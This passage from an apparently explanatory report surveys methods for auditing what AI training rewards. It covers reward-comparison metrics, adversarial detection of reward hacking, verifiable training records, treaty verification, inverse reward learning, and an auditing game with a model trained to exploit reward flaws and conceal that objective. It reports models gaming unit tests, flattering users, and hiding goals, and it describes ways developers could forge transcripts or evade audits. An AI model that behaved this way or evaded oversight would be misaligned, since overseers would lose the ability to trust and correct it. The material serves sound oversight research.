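C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where a is the action taken, and E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A drawn at random. A high potential for s lowers the reward for leaving s, but it lowers the average reward from s equally, and the formula subtracts that average. The potential of s′ cancels in the same way. In the three-state example, with all states equally likely in the averages and no original reward for leaving "fixed", the move from open to found comes out at about −0.23 under both R and R′. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a sample of moves, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 0 for equivalent rewards and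 1 for opposite ones, whatever their scale.

A small EPIC distance comes with a guarantee about regret, the reward lost by following the policy that is best for the wrong reward. The regret is at most

16 × K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ)

where D is the distance, ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward, and K is the largest factor by which either best policy makes some move more often than the sample contains it. If the sample omits a move that one of those policies makes, no finite K exists and the guarantee lapses. It can also be loose. With rewards of +1 or −1, γ = 0.99 and K = 10, a distance of only 0.01 gives a bound of 160, when the largest possible gap between any two policies is 200.

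EPIC's averages include moves that may be impossible, such as going from a fixed bug back to an open one. Gleave and colleagues included these moves deliberately, because a move that is impossible in training may become possible in use. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, object that with a learned reward, this means evaluating the reward outside its training data, where its values are inaccurate.

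STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, compares reward functions within one environment. It treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by shaping or in how they divide the same expected reward among an action's possible outcomes. If an action succeeds half the time, a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure sets the same objective as a reward of 0.5 either way. STARC converts each reward function to a standard form, divides it by its size, and measures the distance between the two converted functions. The distance is zero exactly when both reward functions put all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for finite sets of states and actions, the worst-case regret as a share of the true reward's whole range is at least one constant times the distance and at most another. The constants depend on how the environment responds to actions. EPIC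 offers neither bound in this form.

In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.856 for a STARC metric and 0.778 for EPIC. Estimates in larger environments are less accurate. On a simulated robot arm, the same STARC metric gave about 0.90 for a reward and its shaped copy, whose true distance is 0, and 1.71 for the reward and its negative. The order was correct, so such estimates can rank candidate rewards, but a developer could not derive a guarantee from them.

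Both distances also require a reference reward function, and nobody has a formula for what people want. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models built with different methods or data, and giving more credence to large clusters of similar models. That inference holds only if the models in a cluster don't share a source of error.

### Scoring every one-word answer

A more direct approach is to score a great many responses with a reward model and read the ranking. Christian and colleagues used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the reply, about 256,000 tokens for models built on Google's Gemma and 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3. The search is therefore exhaustive for single-token replies to this prompt.

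Two reward models from the same developer ranked replies quite differently. The one built on Gemma scored variants of "love" highest, and slurs and words for violence lowest. The one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest, and most of its lowest-scoring replies were fragments of program code. When the question changed to one about the worst thing ever, the rankings did not simply reverse, and some non-committal replies, such as "depends", scored well on both questions.

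To compare the reward models with people, Christian and colleagues used 1.8 million votes from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. It averaged 0.29 between models and voters, or agreement on about 64% of pairs if ties are ignored, and 0.55 between one reward model and another, or about 77%. "Black people" ranked near 200th among more than 7,000 items in the human ranking and near 6,600th on average in the models' rankings. The researchers suspect that words for minority groups appear disproportionately in the rejected examples of safety training. The voters were not a representative sample, and a bare phrase gives a reward model little context, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation. An auditor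 who read only the instructions given to human judges would have had no reason to look for it.

### What the base model contributes

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" corresponded to a difference in the underlying language models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, put 54 versions of the question to the same ten reward models and sorted the replies using word lists that psychologists had validated. Models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than models built on Gemma did, and ranked words about relationships lower. The difference was of medium size and, as expected, reversed for questions about the worst thing ever. Before any preference training, the two base models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words.

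Because public reward models differ in many ways, the researchers also trained their own from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. On a set of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two shrank early in training, then levelled off about a third of the way through and never closed. With another dataset, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and reward models built on Qwen still differed from both of the others after that many. A pair that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also showed a striking gap, though that team's method deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its tendencies too.

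An overseer who had the preference data, the loss and every training setting would therefore still need the base model to tell what the reward model rewards. The finding also weakens the argument from clusters, since several reward models may agree because they were trained from the same base model. The effect of these leanings on a finished assistant is less certain, because Christian and colleagues infer it from the highest-scoring words and did not train assistants on the reward models to measure it.

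### Text that no inspector would sample

It is tempting to think that with full access to a reward model, enough testing would settle what it rewards. The difficulty is that training doesn't draw its text from the tester's sample. In the standard theory of this kind of training, the ideal trained model gives a response y a probability proportional to

(probability under the starting model) × e^(β × r(y))

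where β sets how strongly the reward counts against the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose a faulty response has a starting probability of one in a billion and scores 5 points more than everything else. With β = 4, its odds grow by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million, and it ends up as roughly a third of all responses. An inspector who had read a million responses from the starting model would have had about a 0.1% chance of seeing it. Real training only approximates this result, because it has to sample a response before it can reward it, but it may get there through a series of milder versions.

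Real reward models do have gaps that large. Christian and colleagues adapted an algorithm that other researchers had built to defeat chatbots' safety training. The algorithm repeatedly swaps tokens in a response, using the model's parameters to find changes that raise the score. On one Gemma-based model, "LOVE" scored about 4.6 as an answer to what the greatest thing ever is. The search found a three-token reply, two asterisks followed by "LIFE" and a full stop, that scored 9.4. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that difference implies that about 99% of judges would prefer the second reply, which is hard to believe. Longer searches produced ungrammatical strings of praise and formatting marks with scores just as high.

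Gleave and colleagues built an artificial case in which a narrow test fails completely. An agent had to steer around a wall to a goal. Their "Mirage" reward matched the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gave more reward than the goal did. On the moves of an expert, who never went near that spot, Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005, the same as the estimate for the true reward compared with itself. On a mixture of expert and random moves, it was 0.397. Agents trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4 on the true reward, against −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward itself. The broader sample worked because it happened to include the bad spot. For language, where the number of possible responses is enormous, nobody knows how to choose a sample that is broad enough.

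### Training an adversary to find the flaws

One approach is to have an optimiser search for bad responses before the real training run does. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train two models against a reward model with fixed parameters. The Hacker is a language model that earns reward for high scores and for escaping detection. The Auditor is a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations (the numbers computed just before the final score) and estimates the probability that a response is genuine. It learns from responses that people preferred, labelled genuine, and from Hacker responses labelled as exploits. A Hacker response is labelled an exploit if it outscores the preferred response and its activations shift in a different direction from the one that separates preferred from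 rejected responses.

The activations contained information that the score leaves out. The researchers collected 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with rewards above 0.85. The average rewards were similar, at 0.91 and 0.89, because of how the researchers selected them. GPT-4, judging from the text alone, gave average scores of 0.78 and 0.34. The Auditor gave 0.89 and 0.21. To check whether the Auditor had merely learned the direction used to choose its examples, the researchers built a test set in which relying on that direction would give wrong answers. The probability that the Auditor rated a random genuine response above a random exploit fell only from 0.82 to 0.79.

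In a second stage, developers train a new model and multiply each reward by a power of the Auditor's confidence, so that suspected exploits earn little. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary reward | Reward adjusted by the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in to a user who disputes a correct answer | 34.1% | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Average response length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 157 |
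| Games the unit tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 18.4% |
| Passes held-out tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 38.4% |

These are large improvements, but the adjusted model still gamed the tests almost five times as often as it had before reinforcement learning. Another approach, retraining the reward model on the Hacker's output, left the rate at 32.3%, so most of the exploits the Hacker found were not easy to remove with a single repair.

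Multiplying the reward by the squared confidence can favor exploits when scores are negative, and the preference loss doesn't prevent negative scores because it depends only on the differences between them. For example, a genuine response with a score of 2 and a confidence of 0.9 earns 1.62, while an exploit with a score of 3 and a confidence of 0.2 earns 0.12, as intended. Subtracting 10 from both scores changes none of the reward model's predictions about preferences, but the genuine response then earns −6.48 and the exploit earns −0.28, which is the higher reward. The method therefore needs positive scores, and many public reward models give mostly negative ones.

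How well the Auditor detects an exploit also depends on which exploits it was trained on. An Auditor trained on flattery detected length exploits fairly well, and vice versa, but transfer between either of these and the gaming of unit tests was much weaker, at 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs the reward model's internal activations, which outside auditors rarely get, and that it may miss faults in the preference data themselves. If the judges preferred flattering answers, the Auditor would have learned to treat flattery as genuine rather than as an exploit.

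## Proving to an outsider how a model was trained

An outside auditor or a rival government has good reason to doubt a developer's training log, because a developer with something to hide could write a false log that looks clean after the run. But training is a long chain of calculations, each starting from the result of the one before, so outsiders can check part of it. If a developer claims that certain code and data turned one set of weights (the model's parameters) into another, someone else can repeat that stretch of the calculation and see whether the result matches.

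### Committing to a training record

The method depends on cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that give the same string. A developer can therefore hand over the hash of a dataset today without showing the data, and can't pass off a different dataset as the original later. The check then runs as follows:

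1. Before training, the developer hashes the data, the code, the settings and the starting weights, and gives the hashes to the verifier.
2. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and hashes each one. A checkpoint has to hold everything the next step depends on, including the optimiser's running averages, the state of the random number generator and the position in the data.
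3. After training, the developer seals the list of hashes. Only then does the verifier pick some segments (stretches between neighbouring checkpoints) at random. A developer who knew the choice earlier could train honestly on those segments alone.
4. For each chosen segment, the developer hands over the opening checkpoint and the data. The verifier checks them against the hashes, repeats the training and compares the result with the closing checkpoint.

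The data, settings and checkpoints together make up a training transcript. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed using such transcripts to enforce rules on large training runs, both within and between countries. He did not build the design, and it has several open problems. Because a transcript contains what a developer most wants to keep secret, Shavit suggests a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The developer gives the verifier only hashes of the training files and loads the files themselves onto the cluster. The verifier then learns whether the checks succeeded.

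Two honest runs seldom end on exactly the same weights, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions then matters. In arithmetic that keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But 0.4 + 0.4 gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 gives 101. Chips that divide the work differently add in different orders, and the discrepancies grow as training goes on. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, therefore use a test from earlier work that compares the discrepancy with the distance the weights travelled:

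error = ‖Ŵ − W‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖)

Here W₀ is the opening checkpoint, W the closing checkpoint that the developer reported, and Ŵ the verifier's result. If both runs moved the weights a distance of 10 and ended 0.2 apart, the error is 0.02. The verifier accepts errors below a threshold, which it can set by rerunning honest segments and measuring how much the results vary.

Any tolerance lets a cheat make small deviations, which can add up over many segments. Some researchers have therefore tried to make replay exact. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained at higher precision than they needed, rounded the intermediate results, and had the trainer share some of the rounding decisions with the auditor. They got identical results on three types of NVIDIA chip, for models of up to 117 million parameters. Xia,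 Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, instead require the auditor to use matching chips and software, and force the chips to do their sums in a fixed order. They replayed 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every bit matched. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the method slowed training by 13% to 50%, depending on the length of the training texts. Most of the slowdown came from the fixed order, while hashing and recording added less than 1%.

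### How many segments to re-run

The sampling formula from the section on grader inputs applies here too. If the developer misreported 1% of segments, 300 random re-runs miss all of them with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Those re-runs repeat 3% of the training if the developer divided it into 10,000 segments, and 30% if it used 1,000. Shorter segments therefore reduce the computation needed for checking, but they require more storage. Shavit expects a single checkpoint of a large model to take up terabytes. At 5 terabytes each, 10,000 checkpoints fill 50 petabytes, and the developer has to keep them until the verifier has finished.

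Rare cheating is as hard to catch this way as rare grader faults. If one segment in 10,000 is bad, re-running 300 of them has only a 3% chance of including it.

Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds by checking mostly unusual steps. Their system ranks steps by how sharply the loss changed and how far the weights moved, then takes most of its sample from the top 15% and the rest from the other steps. Because the developer reports these figures and could falsify them, the auditor uses them only to choose which steps to check, and replays each chosen step to decide whether it passes. In one test, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps and planted three deceptions. A random audit reached step 35, where the record showed no movement in the weights. The replay gave a movement of about 0.085, and the auditor rejected the run.

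This targeting saves work for some kinds of cheating but not others. In runs of 200 steps, Xia and colleagues secretly quadrupled the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, at five steps. Three of the five landed in the top 15%, and 19 samples gave a 90% chance of picking at least one, compared with 74 for purely random sampling. Skipped updates looked ordinary. In two of three runs, none reached the top 15%, and the targeted method then needed 92 samples. On a smaller model, targeting cut the time for a complete audit by 49% and 67% for two versions of the learning-rate fraud, but increased it by 38% for skipped updates. The researchers chose these sample sizes knowing where the faults were, which a real auditor would not know. A developer who had read their paper would also know to cheat in ways that leave the reported figures smooth, so random sampling seems the safer default.

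### Forged transcripts

Replay assumes that the developer submits the transcript of the run that produced the model. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced this way of checking transcripts so that a model's owner could show they had done the computation needed to train it. Later researchers found ways to forge such proofs with little computation, as *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) recounts. An overseer faces a more determined forger than Jia and colleagues had in mind. Someone who steals a model will only forge a proof if that takes less computation than training. But a developer hiding a forbidden run already has the true transcript, and might be willing to use twice the computation of training to produce a convincing false one.

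Choi and colleagues designed their tests for this harder case. They first prevent the developer from choosing convenient starting weights or a convenient data order. The developer hashes every training example, hashes the combined list together with a random number, and uses the result as the seed for both the starting weights and the data order. Changing one bit of one example then produces a completely different order, so if a forger swaps in a more innocent dataset, the old checkpoints won't match the new order.

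The fit can be tested because models briefly memorise the data they were just trained on. Choi and colleagues measure memorisation of an example as the average loss on held-out text minus the loss on the example. They trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, memorisation of the data used between two consecutive checkpoints was highest at the second checkpoint and then faded. The pattern also appeared in Pythia, a family of public models with a published data order, and was clearer in the 1-billion-parameter version than in the 70-million one. It was weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

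They then attacked their own method in four ways:

| Attack | What the verifier sees |
|---|---|
| Join the start of one run to the end of another | A jump in the weights, and no memory of the data from before the join |
| Fill that gap with invented in-between checkpoints | The invented checkpoints have not memorised their supposed data |
| Train on undeclared extra data | Nothing in the memorisation test, but a re-run of the segment ends on different weights |
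| Skip some of the declared data | Too many declared examples with low memorisation |

Using samples of only 1% of the data, the memorisation test detected the invented checkpoints and even segments that left out 5% of the training examples. The new tests took 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any segments that the verifier re-runs.

Undeclared extra data is the most worrying attack for someone trying to learn what a model was trained to do, and the one that memorisation can't reveal, because the verifier doesn't know which examples to test. Adding 5% program code to one segment caused a visible spike in how far the weights moved, so the verifier knew where to re-run training. Choi and colleagues concede that their methods would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, or small direct edits to the weights, and either could install a backdoor (a hidden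 behaviour that a particular input triggers).

Closer records leave less room for this. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a program that runs beside the training code and computes a fingerprint of the weights at every update. The program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed set of random directions and hashes the result, and it occasionally checks an update by replaying it. An edit that the fingerprint misses has to alter many weights at once, which makes it easier for a replay to catch. Liu and Sharma tested the system on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In a reference run at the 2-billion size, training took at most 1.19 times as long and needed at most 1.11 times as much memory. But the program runs on the developer's own machines, and the guarantee in its fast version depends on the developer being unable to forge or alter it. Liu and Sharma protect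 the program by scrambling its code. That might be enough for their intended use, academic groups competing on a leaderboard, but a government's hackers would have far more time and money to unscramble it.

### Why reinforcement learning is harder to replay

The training data in these experiments existed before training began, but in reinforcement learning the model writes much of its training data during training. The developer can commit in advance to the tasks, reward code and random seeds, but not to trajectories that don't exist yet. Choi and colleagues state that their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning for this reason, and Shavit sees no obvious way to extend his idea of committing to the data beforehand.

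A verifier could treat the recorded trajectories and rewards as an ordinary dataset and re-run only the weight updates. This would confirm that the updates follow from the recorded rewards. To check whether the declared graders produced those rewards and the model itself produced the trajectories, the verifier would also have to re-run the grading and the generation of trajectories.

Rounding is a bigger problem when someone tries to reproduce the model's output. The model draws each token at random from its probabilities, so a tiny numerical difference occasionally changes which token is drawn, and everything after that token diverges. If this happens once in 10,000 tokens, a 10,000-token trajectory has a 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of coming out the same, and all four trajectories in a group have about a 2% chance of doing so.

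The verifier can run the model over the recorded text, rather than regenerate it, and check that the model's internal numbers agree with a stored summary. *TOPLOC* (2025) describes such a method for checking a deployed model's answers. The method stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, tolerates rounding differences between chips, and in tests detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm. Applied to training, it could show that a trajectory came from the right checkpoint, but not that the developer kept every trajectory. A developer could generate a hundred attempts at each task and record only the four that push the model in the direction the developer prefers, and all four would pass the check.

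The environment can also be hard to reproduce. A coding agent may download packages that change from week to week, or search a live website. Even in a closed environment, results can depend on the machine. The textbook script mentioned in the first section fails any program that runs for more than three seconds, so the same program could score 1.0 on the developer's computers and 0.0 on a verifier's slower ones. The developer can record everything the environment returned and let the verifier replay the recording. According to *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), a paper on audit records for reinforcement learning, exact replay shows that nobody altered the record afterwards and that the recorded settings regenerate it, but not that the claimed training procedure produced it.

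If a grader is a language model, the verifier needs its weights, its instructions and the exact text it received. A developer that rents its grader from another company may be unable to supply the weights, and that company may have retired the version by the time of the audit. Even if the verifier has all three, the scores may not repeat. The style grader's scores in the running example varied with a standard deviation of 0.05, so a verifier would have to accept any score within a range, and a dishonest developer could alter scores within that range. Where every attempt passes the tests and only style separates them, small alterations could change what the model learns.

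### Proofs that keep the data private

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check the training without re-running it. The developer rewrites the training calculation as a large set of equations over whole numbers, commits to the weights and all the intermediate values, and answers random challenges that it would almost certainly fail if the values were false. The verifier learns that the equations hold and nothing else about the private inputs. Checking the proof takes seconds at most, but producing it is extremely slow.

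*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that *VeriLoRA* (2025) takes about two to four minutes on a data-centre chip to prove one step of fine-tuning for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself. At the upper figure of 249 seconds, proving a modest run of 1,000 steps would take 69 hours. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a faster system, which takes 17 to 31 seconds a step, but does not report the size of the model.

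The figure of 13 billion is also less impressive than it sounds, because both systems prove training with LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains only a small add-on. Proofs of training a whole network have covered only much smaller networks. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), a system called zkDL proves an update of a network with 10 million parameters in under a second. Another, Kaizen, takes about 15 minutes per update on VGG-11, an image-recognition network (Liang, Guo and colleagues, *zkLLMPoT*, 2026).

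Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove a whole training run by proving the finished model's loss instead. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses some test texts, and the developer proves what loss the model gets on them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the operations they measured took 131 seconds, and this time doesn't depend on how long training lasted. An auditor could use the proof to confirm a claimed test score without seeing the weights. The proof doesn't show what reward the model was trained on, because different kinds of training could produce the same score.

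### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed-off area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. The chip hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a way to extend the signatures to the code and data loaded later for training. A verifier who trusts the chip can then check which program ran on which data without rerunning any of the training.

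Attestation by the chip would suit reinforcement learning better than replay does. If the chip attests that the declared sampling code and graders ran, nobody has to reproduce the random draws or the rounding. Live environments remain a problem, because a signed log can show what a website sent to the program but not whether the developer controlled the website.

Sources from 2026 differ on whether attestation works for jobs spread over several graphics processors. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) relied on an earlier report that it did not yet work. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described a system that encrypts the links between processors and attests to the whole arrangement. The newer account should settle the question for a single machine with several processors, but large training runs use thousands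 of them, and attesting to a whole cluster is a much bigger task. Older equipment needs a compromise, such as the one in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), where the secure part of an ordinary processor holds the model and spot-checks calculations that it hands to a fast but untrusted graphics chip.

The verifier must also trust the hardware maker and the cloud company, which has to protect the machines from physical attack (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026). If the developer owns the machines, it is responsible for protecting them from its own tampering. Shavit notes that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections, and he proposes that inspectors check chips for damage.

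| Method | Largest model | Reported cost | What the verifier relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of sampled segments (Xia and colleagues) | 7 billion parameters for a full audit, 14 billion for replay alone | Training 13–50% slower at 7 billion, plus the re-runs | Access to data and weights; matching chips |
| Fingerprints with occasional replay (Liu and Sharma) | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time | A program that the developer can't forge |
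| Zero-knowledge proof of each step (*VeriLoRA*) | 13 billion, training only an add-on | About 1,000 times the step | Cryptography, and equations that describe the right calculation |
| Secure hardware (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*) | 70 billion, for running a model | Under 7% for running an 8-billion-parameter model; no figure for training | The chip maker and whoever guards the machines |

### Verification between states

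A government that signs an agreement on AI training needs to know that the other side described its declared runs accurately and conducted no others. Even a perfect transcript of a declared run provides no evidence about whether undeclared runs took place elsewhere.

Shavit proposed detecting undeclared training runs by inspecting chips. At random moments, each chip would hash the portion of a model's weights in its memory and keep the hash. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, and for every hash they found, the owner would have to produce a training transcript that leads to those weights. For a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run the size of GPT-3's within 30 days of its end, he calculated that an owner with 100,000 chips would need about 24,300 chip inspections a year, because such a run could use as few as ten modern chips for a year. A run about 400 times larger would require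 only 60. He estimated that 232 inspectors could watch for runs of about 10²⁵ operations worldwide; the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. His estimate assumes ten million chips, and the number of inspections grows with the number of chips. It also assumes that chips carry the logging software and that governments know who owns them, and many chips already sold meet neither condition.

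*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six sources of evidence that could back each other up. One is security features built into the chips. Two more use equipment attached from outside: taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure, for example, electrical power. If declared workloads account for only 70% of the computing that the power readings imply, inspectors know to ask about the rest. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. Baker and colleagues think that states could start on these three soon, but that a determined state could probably get around the technical measures until much more research is done. Partial re-runs also have a gap, because nobody has a reliable test for code and data designed to fool them.

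Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), estimate that logging weights on chips is one to five years away, and propose that the two sides re-run parts of the training in a data centre they both trust. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), examine several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. Their team at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative stresses that an ideal scheme must keep both sides' most important secrets safe. Researchers have built and tested replay on small and medium-sized models, and chip makers sell hardware with attestation, but the trusted clusters, logging chips and vetted cable taps that a treaty would need are still proposals.

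### When the declared objective is a bad one

All these methods check whether a training run matches what the developer declared, so a bad reward can pass if it was declared accurately. Suppose the coding company commits to its reward of 0.8 × T + 0.2 × S, and some of its tests require a typo in the output, like the ones the Qwen Team found. The verifier re-runs the segments, gets the same weights and accepts the run. Xia and colleagues explicitly say that their audit can't catch harmful data if the developer declared it.

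An exact replay would also reproduce honest mistakes. The error that showed Claude's reasoning to some of its graders was in the software that ran, so if Anthropic had committed to that software by hash, a replay would have reproduced the leak along with the rest of the run. But the verifier would then have the genuine code, and could change only the reasoning in a trajectory to see whether the reward changed. Replay makes that test worth doing for an outsider, who otherwise couldn't know that the code being tested was the code that trained the model.

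With a zero-knowledge proof or a sealed cluster, a state could confirm that its rival's training followed the committed reward code without reading that code. But it would have to decide beforehand which properties to check, such as a limit on computation or the absence of certain data, and write each one as an exact technical rule. Baker and colleagues treat whether such rules achieve their political purpose as a separate problem that verification doesn't solve. A rule against training on malicious software is fairly easy to write in this form, but a rule against rewarding deception is much harder, because the two governments would first have to agree on a program that recognises deception.

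## Inferring the objective from the finished model

Hashed records, sealed chips and re-runs all need the developer's cooperation. Without it, an outsider may have only the finished model, either as a file of parameters or as a service that answers questions. Training produced the model's behaviour, so the behaviour is evidence about the training signal. Researchers in robotics and control have long tried to infer reward from behaviour, and the difficulties they found apply to language models too.

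### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward that would explain what an agent does. Suppose an auditor watches the coding agent fix many bugs while the tests are hidden from it. For each bug, the agent can either repair the code or fake a repair by writing code that returns exactly the answers the tests expect. Faking fails unless the agent can read the tests, and the auditor sees it repair the code every time. Here are four rewards it might be pursuing, with effort costing 0.2 for a repair and 0.1 for a fake where effort counts at all:

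| Possible reward | Tests hidden: repair | Tests hidden: fake | Tests visible: repair | Tests visible: fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for working code | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 for passing the tests | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 for passing the tests, minus effort | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 0 for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four rewards fit the record, because none of them makes faking a repair better than fixing the bug when the tests are hidden. Their predictions differ once the agent can read the tests. An agent that aims for working code still fixes the bug, while one that aims to pass the tests with little effort fakes the repair. Under the other two rewards, both choices are equally good.

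Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described the whole set of rewards that fit an agent's behaviour. Each observed choice gives an inequality requiring the chosen action to lead to at least as much expected reward, now and later, as any alternative. Doubling a solution or adding two solutions together gives another solution, and zero reward for everything is always a solution. To choose among them, Ng and Russell suggested preferring rewards under which departing from the observed behaviour loses the most reward. This eliminates the zero reward, but it is a convention not supported by the observed behaviour. In the table, it would leave working code and passed tests tied, with a loss of 1 each.

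The inequalities also assume that the agent chooses well. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). An observer then has to infer both the reward and how the agent turns it into actions. An agent that gets −1 for working code and always picks the action with the lowest reward repairs every bug, whether or not it can read the tests. The same is true of an agent that gets +1 and always picks the action with the highest reward, and of an agent that has no reward and follows the fixed rule "repair bugs". An observer cannot tell the three apart by watching more of their choices.

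Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the auditor's problem, as the paper's title indicates. The reversed agent's description is only two minus signs longer than the sensible agent's, and the fixed-rule agent's may be shorter. An auditor therefore has to assume something about how competent the agent is. This matters whenever a model does harm. If a coding agent deletes a customer's files, its behaviour alone may not show whether it made a mistake or did something that training had rewarded.

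*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several rewards often fit the data equally well, even when the data is unlimited. It works out how much ambiguity remains for different kinds of data, including expert demonstrations and comparisons between trajectories, and how that ambiguity affects different uses of the reward. Some of it is harmless, as when rewards differ only by shaping. But confusing a reward for working code with a reward for passing tests does damage as soon as an agent can read the tests and pass them without writing working code.

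### Reconstructing a language model's reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response, which is more informative than a single choice. In the idealised theory from the section on reward models, training multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(β × r) and rescales the results. An inspector who had the model from before and after training could reverse this:

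r(A) − r(B) = (1/β) × [ln(after(A) / before(A)) − ln(after(B) / before(B))]

Suppose training raised the probability of response A from 2% to 8% and left response B at 5%. If β is 4, A's reward was about 0.35 (ln 4 / 4) higher than B's. An inspector who didn't know β could still compare the sizes of such differences. But real training only approximates the ideal result, so the formula recovers a reward that would explain the finished model, which may not be the one in the developer's code. The formula also gives no reliable information about responses that training never sampled.

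In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tested a different method on two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained both to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to recover that reward from the models. They paired harmless outputs from the trained model with toxic outputs from its earlier version, and fitted a scoring layer on top of the earlier version's activations so that the harmless text scored higher. The loss counted double when the toxic text scored higher.

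On 500 test sentences, half of them toxic, the recovered reward classified 84.15% correctly for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger, slightly better than the original classifier. (The paper's abstract gives a lower figure, "up to 85%".) The researchers also used the recovered rewards to train models again. For the smaller model, the estimated probability of toxic text on a standard set of prompts was 12.4% before reinforcement learning, 6.7% with the original reward and 6.2% with the recovered one. For the larger model, the figures were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%. The recovered reward worked about as well as the original for both models, but the original had hardly reduced the larger model's toxicity.

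The method ran into the problem of multiple solutions, as sixty rounds of fitting on the smaller model gave sixty different rewards. Joselowitz and colleagues examined eight that classified similarly well. Some mainly penalised toxic sentences, while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. They regard this variety as a strength because a developer can pick the version that suits the task, but it is a weakness for an auditor who wants to know which reward a company used.

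A larger limitation is that the researchers knew what they were looking for. They sorted the training pairs by toxicity, and a scorer trained on such pairs will learn something about toxicity whatever the model was rewarded for. For a closed model with an unknown reward, they advise choosing prompts that capture "the property of interest", but the auditor may not know what that property is. The result did depend partly on the model, since accuracy for the smaller one fell to 50%, no better than guessing, when its original training had gone badly. It is also unclear whether the method works on much larger models, such as the one Cursor trained, which has about 2,500 times as many parameters as the larger of these two.

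### Auditing models with planted behaviours

In 2025 Anthropic ran an auditing game to see whether people could find a model's hidden objective. Marks and colleagues gave a model the objective of exploiting flaws in how it is rewarded. They fine-tuned it on invented documents about what reward models prefer, and the model then began to act on those supposed preferences. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes this fine-tuning technique as closely related to its own. Marks and colleagues also trained the model to conceal the objective when questioned. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*).

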